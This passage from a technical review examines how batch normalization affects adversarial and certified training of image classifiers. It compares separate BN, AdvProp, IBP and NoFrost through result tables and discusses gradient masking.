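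Neither comparison isolates the effect of the images. Wang and colleagues' two networks have different weights, so the same channel may respond to different things in each. Xie and Yuille's two BN sets share their filters but have different scale and shift parameters, which change the values that reach later layers.

*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* separates the effect of the inputs from that of the scale and shift parameters, using an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with separate BN. Clean and adversarial images had nearly the same statistics in every layer when they passed through the same parameters, but the statistics were far apart when the images passed through different ones. Most of the gap that Xie and Yuille plotted may therefore come from the parameters.

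The same paper compared attacks with random noise on a network given standard training. At a perturbation size of 16, both shifted the statistics by about the same amount, yet accuracy was 86.6% under noise and zero under attack. A shift in the mean and variance therefore evidently does not explain why adversarial images are so damaging. These tests used CIFAR-10, where Xie and Yuille expect clean and adversarial images to be closer together than on ImageNet, so the results do not settle the question for ImageNet.

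### The exceptions and a rival explanation

Xie and Yuille name some cases in which mixed training with ordinary BN did produce robust networks. One was their own ImageNet network with a perturbation budget of 8 instead of 16. Other researchers had reported the same for the smaller datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Xie and Yuille suggest that simpler images or smaller perturbations bring the clean and adversarial distributions closer, so one set of statistics can work for both.

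The CIFAR-10 exception did not hold up against a stronger attack. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* reports these results for mixed training:

| Budget and BN layers | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, one set | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| 8, separate BN (adversarial set) | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| 16, one set | 93.7% | 29.9% | 0.5% |
| 16, separate BN (adversarial set) | 61.8% | 31.7% | 23.1% |

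This strengthens Xie and Yuille's practical warning, because ordinary BN failed even in a case they thought safe. But it also points to a different cause, gradient masking, which is the usual reason a network resists PGD and then fails against AutoAttack.

In an appendix, Xie and Yuille report evidence for the same conclusion. They repeated their ImageNet training with weaker attacks and tested every network with 2,000-step PGD.

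| Steps in the training attack | Pure adversarial | Mixed, one set | Mixed, separate BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 31.2% |

Training a network with one set of BN layers on both clean and adversarial inputs, using a five-step attack, left it with almost no robustness. Its accuracy was 41.5% against 10 steps of PGD but only 0.2% against 100 steps.

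The two-domain hypothesis does not explain this well. If the distance between the clean and adversarial distributions caused the harm, weakening the training attack should not have made the harm worse. The shorter attacks took larger steps, so they could still use the whole budget, but there is no reason to think they moved images further from the clean distribution than the 30-step attack did.

A rival explanation is that the network learns to defeat the training attack instead of becoming robust. It can lower its loss on adversarial images by classifying everything within the perturbation budget correctly, which usually reduces clean accuracy, or by developing gradients that misdirect an attack with few steps. Mixed training favors the second solution because half of the loss depends on clean images. A weaker training attack is also easier to misdirect.

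The clean accuracies fit this account. On ImageNet, the mixed network trained with five attack steps reached 78.6%, almost the same as with standard training. On CIFAR-10, raising the perturbation budget from 8 to 16 increased clean accuracy from 88.1% to 93.7%, although real robustness to larger perturbations should have lowered it.

Kurakin and colleagues had seen a similar failure with their mixed batches. Their network, trained on single-step attacks, was 73.9% accurate against such an attack at a budget of 16 but only 1.5% accurate against a multi-step one. In some runs the network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They concluded that an attack computed from the true label leaves a simple pattern in the image, which the network learns to recognize.

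Under the rival explanation, separate BN may succeed because it lets the network handle adversarial images without having to preserve clean accuracy at the same time. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* makes a similar argument, describing mixed training as two tasks rather than two domains. In one test, training kept a single set of BN layers but added a loss term that penalized different outputs for an image and its attacked version. At a budget of 16, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, about the same as with separate BN, while clean accuracy fell to 68.9%.

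A network can therefore be robust with pooled statistics, at least on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille added a similar term, logit pairing, and gained only 2.1 points, so the remedy may not work everywhere.

### AdvProp: using adversarial images to raise clean accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used separate BN for a different purpose. Their method, AdvProp, treats adversarial images as extra training data for a network that will classify ordinary photographs. It has a main set of BN layers for clean images and an auxiliary set for adversarial ones. Each training step works as follows:

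1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Attack the network with the auxiliary BN layers switched on, producing an adversarial version of each image.
3. Pass the clean batch through the network with the main BN layers and compute its loss.
4. Pass the adversarial batch through with the auxiliary BN layers and compute its loss.
5. Add the two losses and update all the weights.

The auxiliary layers add about 0.5% to the number of parameters during training and none to the finished network, which doesn't need them. The attacks are much weaker than Xie and Yuille's, with budgets of 1 to 4 in the main experiments.

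On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of every residual network that Xie and colleagues tested, while mixed training with one set of BN layers lowered it. Both methods used a perturbation budget of 4.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Mixed, one set of BN layers | 73.5% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
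| AdvProp | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

Most of the AdvProp experiments used EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers ranging from the small B0 to the large B7. AdvProp raised B7's ImageNet accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%, and that of a still larger version, B8, from 84.8% to 85.5%, at the time the best ImageNet result without extra data. B8 trained with AdvProp also beat a network with about nine times as many parameters that was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

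The gains were larger on harder test sets. On 7,500 unaltered but difficult photographs, B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. On images with their texture removed, it rose from 21.8% to 26.6%. On images damaged by noise, blur and similar effects, a standard error score fell from 59.4 to 52.9. Mixed training with one set of BN layers scored 40.4%, 25.1% and 56.0 on the same three tests, so part of each gain came from the adversarial images themselves.

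Separate BN mattered less in large networks. With a budget of 4, AdvProp beat ordinary mixed training by 0.9 points on B0 but by only 0.1 on B7. Xie and colleagues suggest that a large network can learn one representation that suits both kinds of image. They also classified clean images with the auxiliary BN layers. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points on B0 but by only 1.9 on B7, which they read as a smaller mismatch in the larger network. But the two sets of BN layers also differ in their scale and shift, so the test does not measure a difference in statistics alone.

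Separate BN layers also help with images that are not adversarial. The training data included photographs that software had rotated, sheared or otherwise altered. When Xie and colleagues gave these a third set of BN layers, B0's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9%.

AdvProp's results measure accuracy on clean and damaged images, not resistance to attack. The finished network uses the BN layers trained on clean images. In the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, the network using the corresponding layers had only 0.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8.

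### Later uses of separate BN

Other researchers soon adopted separate BN when training on both clean and adversarial images. Some used it in contrastive pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabeled images by giving similar representations to two altered versions of the same image. In *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) added adversarial versions, then fine-tuned the network on labeled CIFAR-10 images with adversarial training. Pretraining with one set of BN layers gave 73.2% clean and 40.1% robust accuracy, worse than no pretraining (79.9% and 49.4%). Pretraining with separate BN gave 82.2% and 52.8%. *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (2020) also used AdvProp's two sets of BN layers.

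Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) ran a more demanding test in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They trained on clean and adversarial images with a loss term that pulls their internal representations together, and measured robustness with AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8. On CIFAR-10, separate BN raised robust accuracy from 46.5% to 48.0% in an 18-layer residual network and from 41.2% to 47.3% in a larger one. Clean accuracy rose by about a percentage point in both.

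These gains are much smaller than the 39-point gain from separate BN at the same budget without such a term. This suggests that the extra term prevents most of the collapse on CIFAR-10 and that separate BN then adds a modest improvement.

Not every network with two sets of BN layers supports the two-domain hypothesis. In *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), both sets receive adversarial images. The method fine-tunes a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet. One set of layers keeps the statistics from that earlier training, and the other uses those of the current batch. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.5% to 49.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.5% to 26.7% on CIFAR-100, but fell by half a percentage point on a set of bird photographs. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the preserved statistics and to larger, steadier gradients during training, neither of which depends on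 separating clean and adversarial images.

Separate BN remains in use. In *SOLAR*, Tareen, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a single network containing several smaller ones, each with one BN set for clean inputs and another for adversarial inputs. In *UNIFY*, Tareen and Yuan (2026) applied the same idea outside adversarial training, using a separate set of BN layers for each of five image datasets.

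## The view that batch normalization helps adversarial training

Xie and Yuille's warning does not apply to pure adversarial training, because BN then averages over adversarial examples only. Sridhar and colleagues argue that BN helps in this setting because adversarial training is unstable and BN stabilizes it. They tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both PGD training and certified training, which produces networks that a computer can prove are resistant to attack.

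### Why adversarial training is unstable

When adversarial training goes wrong, the weights change by too much at each step. At worst, the network assigns every image to the same class. The risk grows with the perturbation budget. Sridhar and colleagues blame a sharply curved loss and constant shifts in the values that reach the deeper layers.

For a single weight $w$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$ at each step. If $\eta$ is 0.1, a curvature of 10 takes $w$ to the minimum in one step, but a curvature of 30 multiplies it by −2, so it moves further away each time. A network's curvature depends on the direction in which its weights change. The largest curvature is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Adversarial training adds another difficulty, because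 a tiny change in the weights can make a different perturbation the most harmful one, and the gradient then jumps.

On every tenth batch, Sridhar and colleagues recorded the size of the gradient, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the mean and variance of the network's deepest channels. With BN, the gradient and eigenvalue were much smaller and stabilized during training, and the mean and variance fluctuated less from batch to batch. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that BN helps partly by steadying the mean and variance, an explanation Santurkar and colleagues rejected for standard training.

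The evidence on curvature is more convincing than the evidence on fluctuations. Sridhar and colleagues divided each fluctuation curve by its own standard deviation, which gives every curve the same overall spread. A steadier curve therefore means only that the changes between batches were small compared with the drift over all of training. BN also sets the mean and variance of each channel directly, so some steadying is bound to occur. Because BN changed both the curvature and the fluctuations, we cannot tell from the experiment which of them mattered. The smoothing is not guaranteed either, since Soleymani and colleagues proved that a BN network's worst-case sensitivity to its weights can grow exponentially with depth.

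### Results for pure adversarial training

Most of the PGD experiments used a plain network with five convolutional layers and 17 million weights. Sridhar and colleagues trained it with a slightly larger perturbation budget than they used for testing. The CIFAR-10 results follow, with budgets in units of 1/255.

| Training budget | Test budget | Clean accuracy, no BN | Clean accuracy, BN | AutoAttack, no BN | AutoAttack, BN |
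|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 8 | 65.05% | 75.52% | 34.54% | 39.44% |
| 11 | 10 | 55.78% | 69.11% | 28.49% | 33.62% |
| 17.6 | 16 | 38.89% | 54.20% | 16.87% | 22.49% |

BN raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at every budget. As the budget increased, the gain in clean accuracy grew from 10.5 to 15.3 points, while the gain under AutoAttack grew only from 4.9 to 5.6. Gradient masking does not explain the improvement in robustness. At the smallest budget, the model without BN was 4.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 200-step PGD, and the model with BN was 3.8 points less accurate. If BN had merely masked the gradients, this gap should have been larger with BN than without it.

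On MNIST, BN raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.3 to 0.5 points at the two smaller budgets. At a training budget of 0.4, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the network without BN failed to train. With BN, it reached 99.5% clean accuracy and 94.1% under AutoAttack at a test budget of 0.3. Small networks gained the most. At a test budget of 0.2, BN raised accuracy under PGD from 92.9% to 97.0% for a network with two convolutional layers, but by only about half a point for two larger networks. Earlier research found that small networks are more likely to develop dead layers, which output only zeros.

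These results show that BN helped under one set of training choices. Both networks used the same learning rate, which may have suited the one with BN better. Sridhar and colleagues note that increasing the budget gradually during training also reduces instability, so a network without BN might close part of the gap that way.

### One network under three kinds of training

Sridhar and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with and without BN, using pure adversarial training, mixed training and a widely used alternative called TRADES. TRADES combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for giving an image and its attacked version different class probabilities. The budget was 16/255 in both training and testing.

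| Training | Clean accuracy, no BN | Clean accuracy, BN | AutoAttack, no BN | AutoAttack, BN | Effect of BN under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure adversarial | 55.84% | 66.44% | 21.33% | 24.26% | +2.9 points |
| TRADES | 67.26% | 70.42% | 17.34% | 17.18% | −0.2 points |
| Mixed | 81.07% | 51.34% | 16.47% | 12.46% | −4.0 points |

BN raises robust accuracy in the top row of the table and lowers it in the bottom row, although the architecture, the data and the budget are the same in both. These results contradict both the view that BN always makes a network easier to fool and the view that it always helps by stabilizing training. Whether BN helps or harms evidently depends on what else is in the training loss, as Xie and Yuille held.

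The columns without BN provide a comparison that Xie and Yuille's experiments lacked. Replacing pure adversarial training with mixed training lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.9 points even in the network with no BN layers, and by 11.8 points in the network with BN. So BN accounts for roughly seven points of the loss, and the rest comes from training one network to do well on both clean and adversarial images.

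The TRADES row is harder to reconcile with the two-domain hypothesis, because TRADES also trains on clean and attacked images together, yet BN did almost no harm. The penalty may be the reason, since *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* found that a similar term restored robustness without separate BN layers. Another possibility is that BN did some harm but its stabilizing effect made up for it.

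With BN, mixed training gave a clean accuracy of 51.3%, well below the 66.4% from pure adversarial training, although adding clean images normally raises clean accuracy. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* reports almost the opposite failure for the same dataset, budget and number of layers: high clean accuracy and almost no robustness. The way the batches pass through the network might explain the difference. If clean and attacked images go through in separate batches, each batch is normalized with its own statistics during training, but the running statistics used at test time are a blend that fits neither type of image. Sridhar and colleagues do not say which arrangement they used. Mixed training with one set of BN layers fails in both studies, but the size of the harm clearly depends on details of the setup.

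### Why Benz and colleagues found no effect

Benz and colleagues, who found that BN makes networks more vulnerable after standard training, also tried pure adversarial training. In an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, BN then made no difference to robust accuracy or to LIGS, their measure of how steady the gradient is. LIGS stayed close to 1 throughout. They consider this reasonable because adversarial training discards non-robust features, leaving none for BN to favor.

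Sridhar and colleagues found a gain of 2.9 to 5.6 points on the same dataset, but the two groups used very different attacks, so their results may not conflict.

| | Sridhar and colleagues | Benz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attack | change per pixel | Euclidean length of the whole change |
| Training budget | 8.8/255 to 17.6/255 | 0.5 |
| Test budget | 8/255 to 16/255 | 0.25 |
| Steps in the training attack | 10 | 7 |
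| Test attack | PGD and AutoAttack | 10-step PGD |

A change of Euclidean length 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 1.2/255, and a change of length 0.5 alters each by about 2.3/255. Benz and colleagues therefore trained against much weaker attacks, which cause less instability for BN to reduce. They also tested on only 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of around 1.5 points, so they could have missed a small effect. The most likely interpretation is that BN matters little when the perturbation budget is small and helps when it is large, though nobody has tested the same pair of networks across the whole range.

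Neither group found that BN reduced robustness in pure adversarial training, so the harm seen after standard training does not occur there.

How BN layers are trained may matter, as well as whether they are present. Walter and colleagues made a network moderately robust by adversarially training only its BN layers. In *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, Zeise and Vlaar later studied how different ways of optimizing these layers affect the outcome of adversarial training.

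### Certified training

An attack can show that a network is vulnerable but cannot prove that it is safe, because a stronger attack might succeed. To make such a proof possible, certified training replaces the loss on an attacked image with an upper limit on the loss that any allowed perturbation could cause. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably labels correctly under every allowed perturbation.

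The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of the network $y = 2 - \max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2. Replacing negative values with zero leaves a range of 0 to 2, so $y$ also lies between 0 and 2, which proves that $y$ is never negative. In an image classifier, the proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

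IBP takes little compute but gives loose bounds because it treats every value as independent. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, it gives $x - x$ a range of −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0. Such overestimates build up from layer to layer and make training unstable.

The training loss has the same form as in mixed adversarial training:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(z_{\text{worst}},y\big).$$

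Here $z_{\text{worst}}$ combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others. Sridhar and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 0.5 during training, so half of the final loss came from clean images, the condition under which BN had failed before.

What differs is the choice of statistics. Following an earlier certified-training method, Sridhar and colleagues computed μ and σ from the clean batch alone and used them to normalize both the clean values and the bounds. For an interval with midpoint $c$ and half-width $r$, the BN layer gives

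$$c' = \gamma\,\frac{c-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\kappa}}+\beta, \qquad r' = \frac{|\gamma|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\kappa}}\,r .$$

With a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 2, γ = 4 and β = 1, the interval from 4 to 6 becomes 3 to 7. The running statistics also come only from clean images, so the network uses the same kind of normalization in training and testing. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that mixed training and TRADES might also work with BN if the statistics came from only one kind of image, but they did not test this.

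They compared IBP with and without BN, and also compared IBP to CROWN-IBP, a slower method that uses tighter bounds early in training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Data and test budget | IBP, no BN | CROWN-IBP, no BN | IBP, BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.9 / 91.3 | 98.2 / 93.0 | 98.2 / 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.2 / 43.3 | 69.7 / 47.1 | 66.9 / 46.2 |
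| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.1 / 25.3 | 48.5 / 26.5 | 48.6 / 27.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 38.6 / 19.7 | 40.1 / 23.1 | 40.9 / 24.4 |

BN improved IBP in every row of the table. With BN, IBP performed about as well as CROWN-IBP and took 1.2 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.4 for CROWN-IBP. The CROWN-IBP models here had no BN layers, so the table does not show which method is better when both use BN.

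*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a more specific reason why BN helps. A unit whose highest possible value is below zero always outputs zero after the ReLU, whatever the attacker does. Its bounds are therefore perfectly tight, and IBP training pushes more units into this inactive state. If too many units are inactive, the network can't classify well. BN counters this by centering the bounds around zero before it applies the scale and shift, which keeps more units active.

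In their CIFAR-10 tests at a budget of 8/255, repeated five times, the benefit of BN depended on where it was placed. After 160 epochs, certified accuracy was 30.6% without BN and 30.8% with BN after the convolutional layers only. Adding BN to the hidden fully connected layer as well, which earlier work had not done, raised certified accuracy to 33.0% and clean accuracy from 42.8% to 46.2%. After only 70 epochs, full BN was barely better than none (30.1% against 29.8%). New starting weights and two extra loss terms brought the 160-epoch certified accuracy to 34.4%, so BN accounted for more than half of the total improvement.

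By 2024, BN was a standard part of certified training. Mao and colleagues built it into their benchmark but found two common errors in other researchers' code for it. Some programs split a large batch into parts to save memory and normalized each part separately, which made the statistics less accurate. Others used running statistics for the attack and the robust loss but batch statistics for the clean loss, so the two losses were in effect computed on different networks. Mao and colleagues instead computed the statistics once for each full clean batch and used them throughout.

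Their versions of the leading methods nearly all gained certified accuracy, which they credit partly to the corrected BN. They say they cannot fully separate its effect from that of better tuning, because the correction also made new settings possible. They reported the gains separately in one case, IBP on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where the new code raised certified accuracy from 93.1% to 93.18% and tuning then raised it to 93.8%. Their best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 had 35.4% certified and 54.3% clean accuracy. A network trained with ordinary PGD had similar accuracy under AutoAttack (35.9%) and much higher clean accuracy (78.7%), but the verifier could not certify any of the ten images they tried.

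## The view that normalization layers should be removed

Separate BN requires knowing which set of layers to use on each test image, but in practice nobody labels test images as clean or adversarial. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the BN layers. Like Xie and Yuille, they blame the statistics that clean and adversarial images share, and they expect a network without BN to handle the mixture. Their method, NoFrost ("normalizer-free robust training"), relies on a 2021 DeepMind design for training deep residual networks without normalization.

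### How a deep network trains without normalization

A residual network is a chain of blocks. Each block passes its input through a few layers, called the residual branch, and adds the result back to the input. The values spread out a little more with every addition. BN controls this by rescaling the values inside each branch. Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, instead calculate the growth in advance and divide it out. Their block computes

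$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \alpha\, f_\ell\!\left(\frac{x_\ell}{\beta_\ell}\right), \qquad \beta_\ell = \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(x_\ell)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(x_{\ell+1}) = \operatorname{Var}(x_\ell) + \alpha^2 .$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the residual branch, and α and β are unrelated to the attack's step size and BN's shift. Dividing the branch's input by $\beta_\ell$ gives it variance 1. The starting weights keep the variance at 1 through the branch, so each block adds α² to the total variance. With α = 0.2 and a starting variance of 1, the variance is 1.04 after one block and 2 after 25, which makes β about 1.41 for the next block. The accumulation restarts at each block that shrinks the image. Each β is fixed before training, so it doesn't depend on the image or batch.

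Scaling the branches does not solve a second problem, which Brock and colleagues call mean shift. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so its outputs have a positive mean, about 0.4 for inputs from a standard normal distribution. Unless a filter's weights add up to exactly zero, which random weights almost never do, this positive mean pushes the filter's output in the same direction for every image. The shift grows with depth, and an untrained deep network may give every image the same label. BN removes the shift by subtracting the mean. Brock and colleagues remove it by adjusting the weights, a step they call scaled weight standardization:

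$$\hat W_{ij} = g\,\frac{W_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt{N}} .$$

Row $i$ holds the weights that feed output $i$, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The fan-in $N$ is the number of input values that each output adds up, which is 576 for a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels. Each adjusted row sums to zero, so a mean shared by all the inputs cancels out. The ReLU values have a variance of about 0.34, and the output's variance is $g^2$ times that, so setting the constant $g$ to 1.71 brings the output's variance to 1.

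Wang and colleagues reprint this formula but mistakenly describe $N$ as the batch size. With their batches of 256, the filter above would produce 576/256 = 2.25 times the intended variance. The error is probably only in the text, since they used the published network design.

Scaled weight standardization acts on the weights and does not use statistics of the values passing through the network. The network therefore computes the same function in training and testing, apart from any random regularization. An attacker cannot shift any statistics by altering an image, which is also true of deployed BN.

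With extra regularization, these networks, called NF-ResNets, matched BN networks on ImageNet at a batch size of 1,024 but did worse at 4,096 and above. Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, fixed this with adaptive gradient clipping. It limits the gradient $G_i$ for each row of weights $W_i$ relative to the size of that row:

$$G_i \;\to\; \tau\,\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert}{\lVert G_i\rVert}\,G_i \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{\lVert G_i\rVert}{\lVert W_i\rVert} > \tau .$$

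If a row of weights has length 2 and the threshold τ is 0.01, the gradient's length can be at most 0.02. A gradient of length 0.1 is therefore scaled down to 0.02, with its direction unchanged. The method treats any row shorter than 0.001 as having that length, so that weights starting at zero can still change. With clipping, training was stable at a batch size of 4,096, and the largest network reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, which was then the best result without extra data.

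Brock and colleagues said they removed BN because it is slow, behaves differently in training and testing, and makes the output for one training image depend on the others in the batch. Vulnerability to adversarial attacks was not among their reasons.

### NoFrost on ImageNet

NoFrost is mixed adversarial training with λ = 0.5 on an NF-ResNet. Wang and colleagues trained 26-layer and 50-layer versions on ImageNet for 90 epochs, using a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 8. They compared NoFrost with ordinary mixed training, TRADES, FAT (which stops each training attack soon after it succeeds), and a combination of TRADES and FAT. In the 50-layer results below, "Adaptive PGD" is the version from AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss.

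| Training | Clean | PGD | Adaptive PGD | Momentum attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack (fast version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, BN | 76.06% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Mixed, BN | 59.28% | 13.57% | 7.80% | 10.28% | 40.2% | 6.23% |
| TRADES, BN | 49.25% | 14.80% | 9.20% | 12.97% | 39.5% | 6.66% |
| FAT, BN | 58.94% | 12.45% | 5.48% | 12.56% | 51.4% | 4.73% |
| TRADES-FAT, BN | 60.52% | 11.67% | 4.71% | 11.28% | 48.6% | 3.87% |
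| NoFrost | 74.06% | 22.45% | 11.96% | 36.11% | 43.1% | 9.36% |

NoFrost was 14.8 points more accurate than mixed training with BN on clean images, and it was also more accurate under every attack. Its clean accuracy was only two points below that of standard training with BN. Wang and colleagues' abstract gives 23.56% as the accuracy under PGD, but both tables that report this result have 22.45%.

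The gain in robustness was smaller with 26 layers. NoFrost raised clean accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%, but raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 3.8% to 5.0%, compared with 4.6% for TRADES-FAT. Three training runs of NoFrost differed by about a tenth of a point, so the gain in robustness is unlikely to be chance.

NoFrost also compared well with separate BN. A 26-layer network using the clean set of BN layers had 69.7% clean accuracy but 0% accuracy under adaptive PGD. One blend of the two sets' outputs roughly matched NoFrost's 6.3% accuracy under that attack, but its clean accuracy was only 57.1%.

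Removing BN does not make a network robust at a per-pixel budget of 8/255 unless the network is also trained on adversarial images. After standard training, a 50-layer NF-ResNet had 75.0% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD. This does not contradict Galloway and colleagues or Benz and colleagues, who used budgets of 1/255 or less on ImageNet. At 8/255, undefended networks fail with or without BN, so there is no difference to measure.

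Wang and colleagues then added two more kinds of altered image to the clean and adversarial training images. With BN, this combination gave the worst results on most tests. With 26 normalizer-free layers, it gave the best results on all the tests of damaged images, drawings and sketches, and under both attacks they tried. Accuracy on damaged images and sketches does not depend on how well an attack works, so these results are good evidence that BN works poorly with a mixture of image types.

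The comparison changes more than BN, because an NF-ResNet also has standardized weights and rescaled branches. However, in Sridhar and colleagues' simpler comparison, removing BN from their mixed training also improved both clean and robust accuracy.

### The comparison with pure adversarial training

The table above leaves out pure adversarial training with full-strength attacks, the setting in which BN does no known harm. MadryLab's 2019 software library *robustness* includes a suitable network for comparison, a ResNet-50 with BN that students trained on ImageNet at a budget of 8. Its accuracy is 47.9% on clean images and 19.6% under 20 steps of PGD. Its PGD accuracy is six points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' mixed BN network, so NoFrost's lead under PGD is 2.8 points instead of 8.9. The students did no tuning. They expected tuning to add a few points, which might close the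 gap. However, NoFrost's lead in clean accuracy grows to 26 points.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare NoFrost at smaller training budgets with FastAT and FreeAT, two forms of pure adversarial training that need less computation. All the networks have 50 layers.

| Budget | Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | FastAT | 60.90% | 44.27% | 44.20% |
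| 2 | FreeAT | 64.45% | 43.52% | 43.39% |
| 2 | NoFrost | 69.87% | 48.60% | 48.23% |
| 4 | FastAT | 55.45% | 32.10% | 31.67% |
| 4 | FreeAT | 60.21% | 32.77% | 31.88% |
| 4 | NoFrost | 66.05% | 36.14% | 36.05% |

NoFrost leads on every measure. It also beats MadryLab's network for a budget of 4, which has 62.4% clean accuracy and 33.6% under PGD. The extra 40 attack steps lower NoFrost's accuracy by less than half a point, so PGD seems to work properly against it at these budgets, though nobody has reported AutoAttack results for these networks.

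NoFrost's clean accuracy is 69.9% at a perturbation budget of 2, 66.1% at 4 and 74.1% at 8. Clean accuracy should fall as a model is trained to resist larger perturbations, so the last figure should be the lowest. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they changed other training settings, which could explain the rise. But mixed training with ordinary BN showed the same reversal on CIFAR-10, where gradient masking was the likely cause.

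### Are NoFrost's gradients masked?

At a budget of 8, NoFrost's accuracy falls from 22.45% under plain PGD to 11.96% under adaptive PGD, although both attacks use the same loss and 20 steps. Plain PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least a tenth of the test images. It also missed adversarial examples for the BN networks. Under the fast version of AutoAttack, NoFrost kept 42% of its PGD accuracy, compared with 46% for mixed training with BN and 33% for TRADES-FAT, so the PGD figures are too high for all of these networks, not only for NoFrost.

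NoFrost does differ from the BN networks under the momentum attack, a relative of PGD that moves along a running total of the gradients from all its steps so far. This attack was about as strong as PGD or stronger against every 50-layer BN network with adversarial training, but it left NoFrost with 36.11% accuracy, well above the 22.45% under PGD. The 26-layer NoFrost was also more accurate under the momentum attack (21.8%) than under PGD (12.2%). Adding up past gradients strengthens an attack if they point roughly the same way and weakens it if their direction keeps changing. NoFrost's gradients therefore probably change direction quickly within the budget, which can make other gradient attacks less effective too.

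Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled NoFrost on 42% of the images that the network had classified correctly, compared with 32% for mixed training with BN and between 13% and 20% for the other three adversarially trained networks. Under PGD, a gradient attack, NoFrost lost 70% of its correct answers, no more than any of those four. Masked gradients would produce this pattern of doing relatively well against gradient attacks and relatively badly against an attack without them. The pattern could also arise because NoFrost correctly classifies many images that the BN networks get wrong, and these are probably hard cases that even a weak attack can flip. Square Attack was weak here because Wang and colleagues allowed it only 400 tries per image, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack.

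The AutoAttack result is inconclusive because it comes from the fast version, which contains only two of the four attacks, both gradient-based. Even the full version can overestimate robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes an ensemble that kept about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, partly because of gradient masking, and argues for attacks designed for the specific network.

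*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* states that NoFrost, Wang and colleagues' method, loses robustness against stronger attacks. It reports no test of this and cites a discussion in the public repository for NoFrost's code. Its own experiments give indirect reason to doubt NoFrost's robustness. In mixed training at a budget of 4, a 50-layer residual network and a vision transformer both lost almost all their robustness when clean and adversarial images shared every parameter, as they do in NoFrost. But those networks trained against a two-step attack, while NoFrost trained against a ten-step one. Xie and Yuille found that mixed training is far more likely to fail when the training attack is weaker.

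The evidence suggests that masking inflates at least NoFrost's PGD and momentum results. NoFrost's true robust accuracy at a budget of 8 is at most 9.4%, and its three-point lead under AutoAttack over mixed training with BN might not hold under a stronger test. Its high clean accuracy is measured without any attack, so masking cannot have inflated it.

### Margins and smoothness

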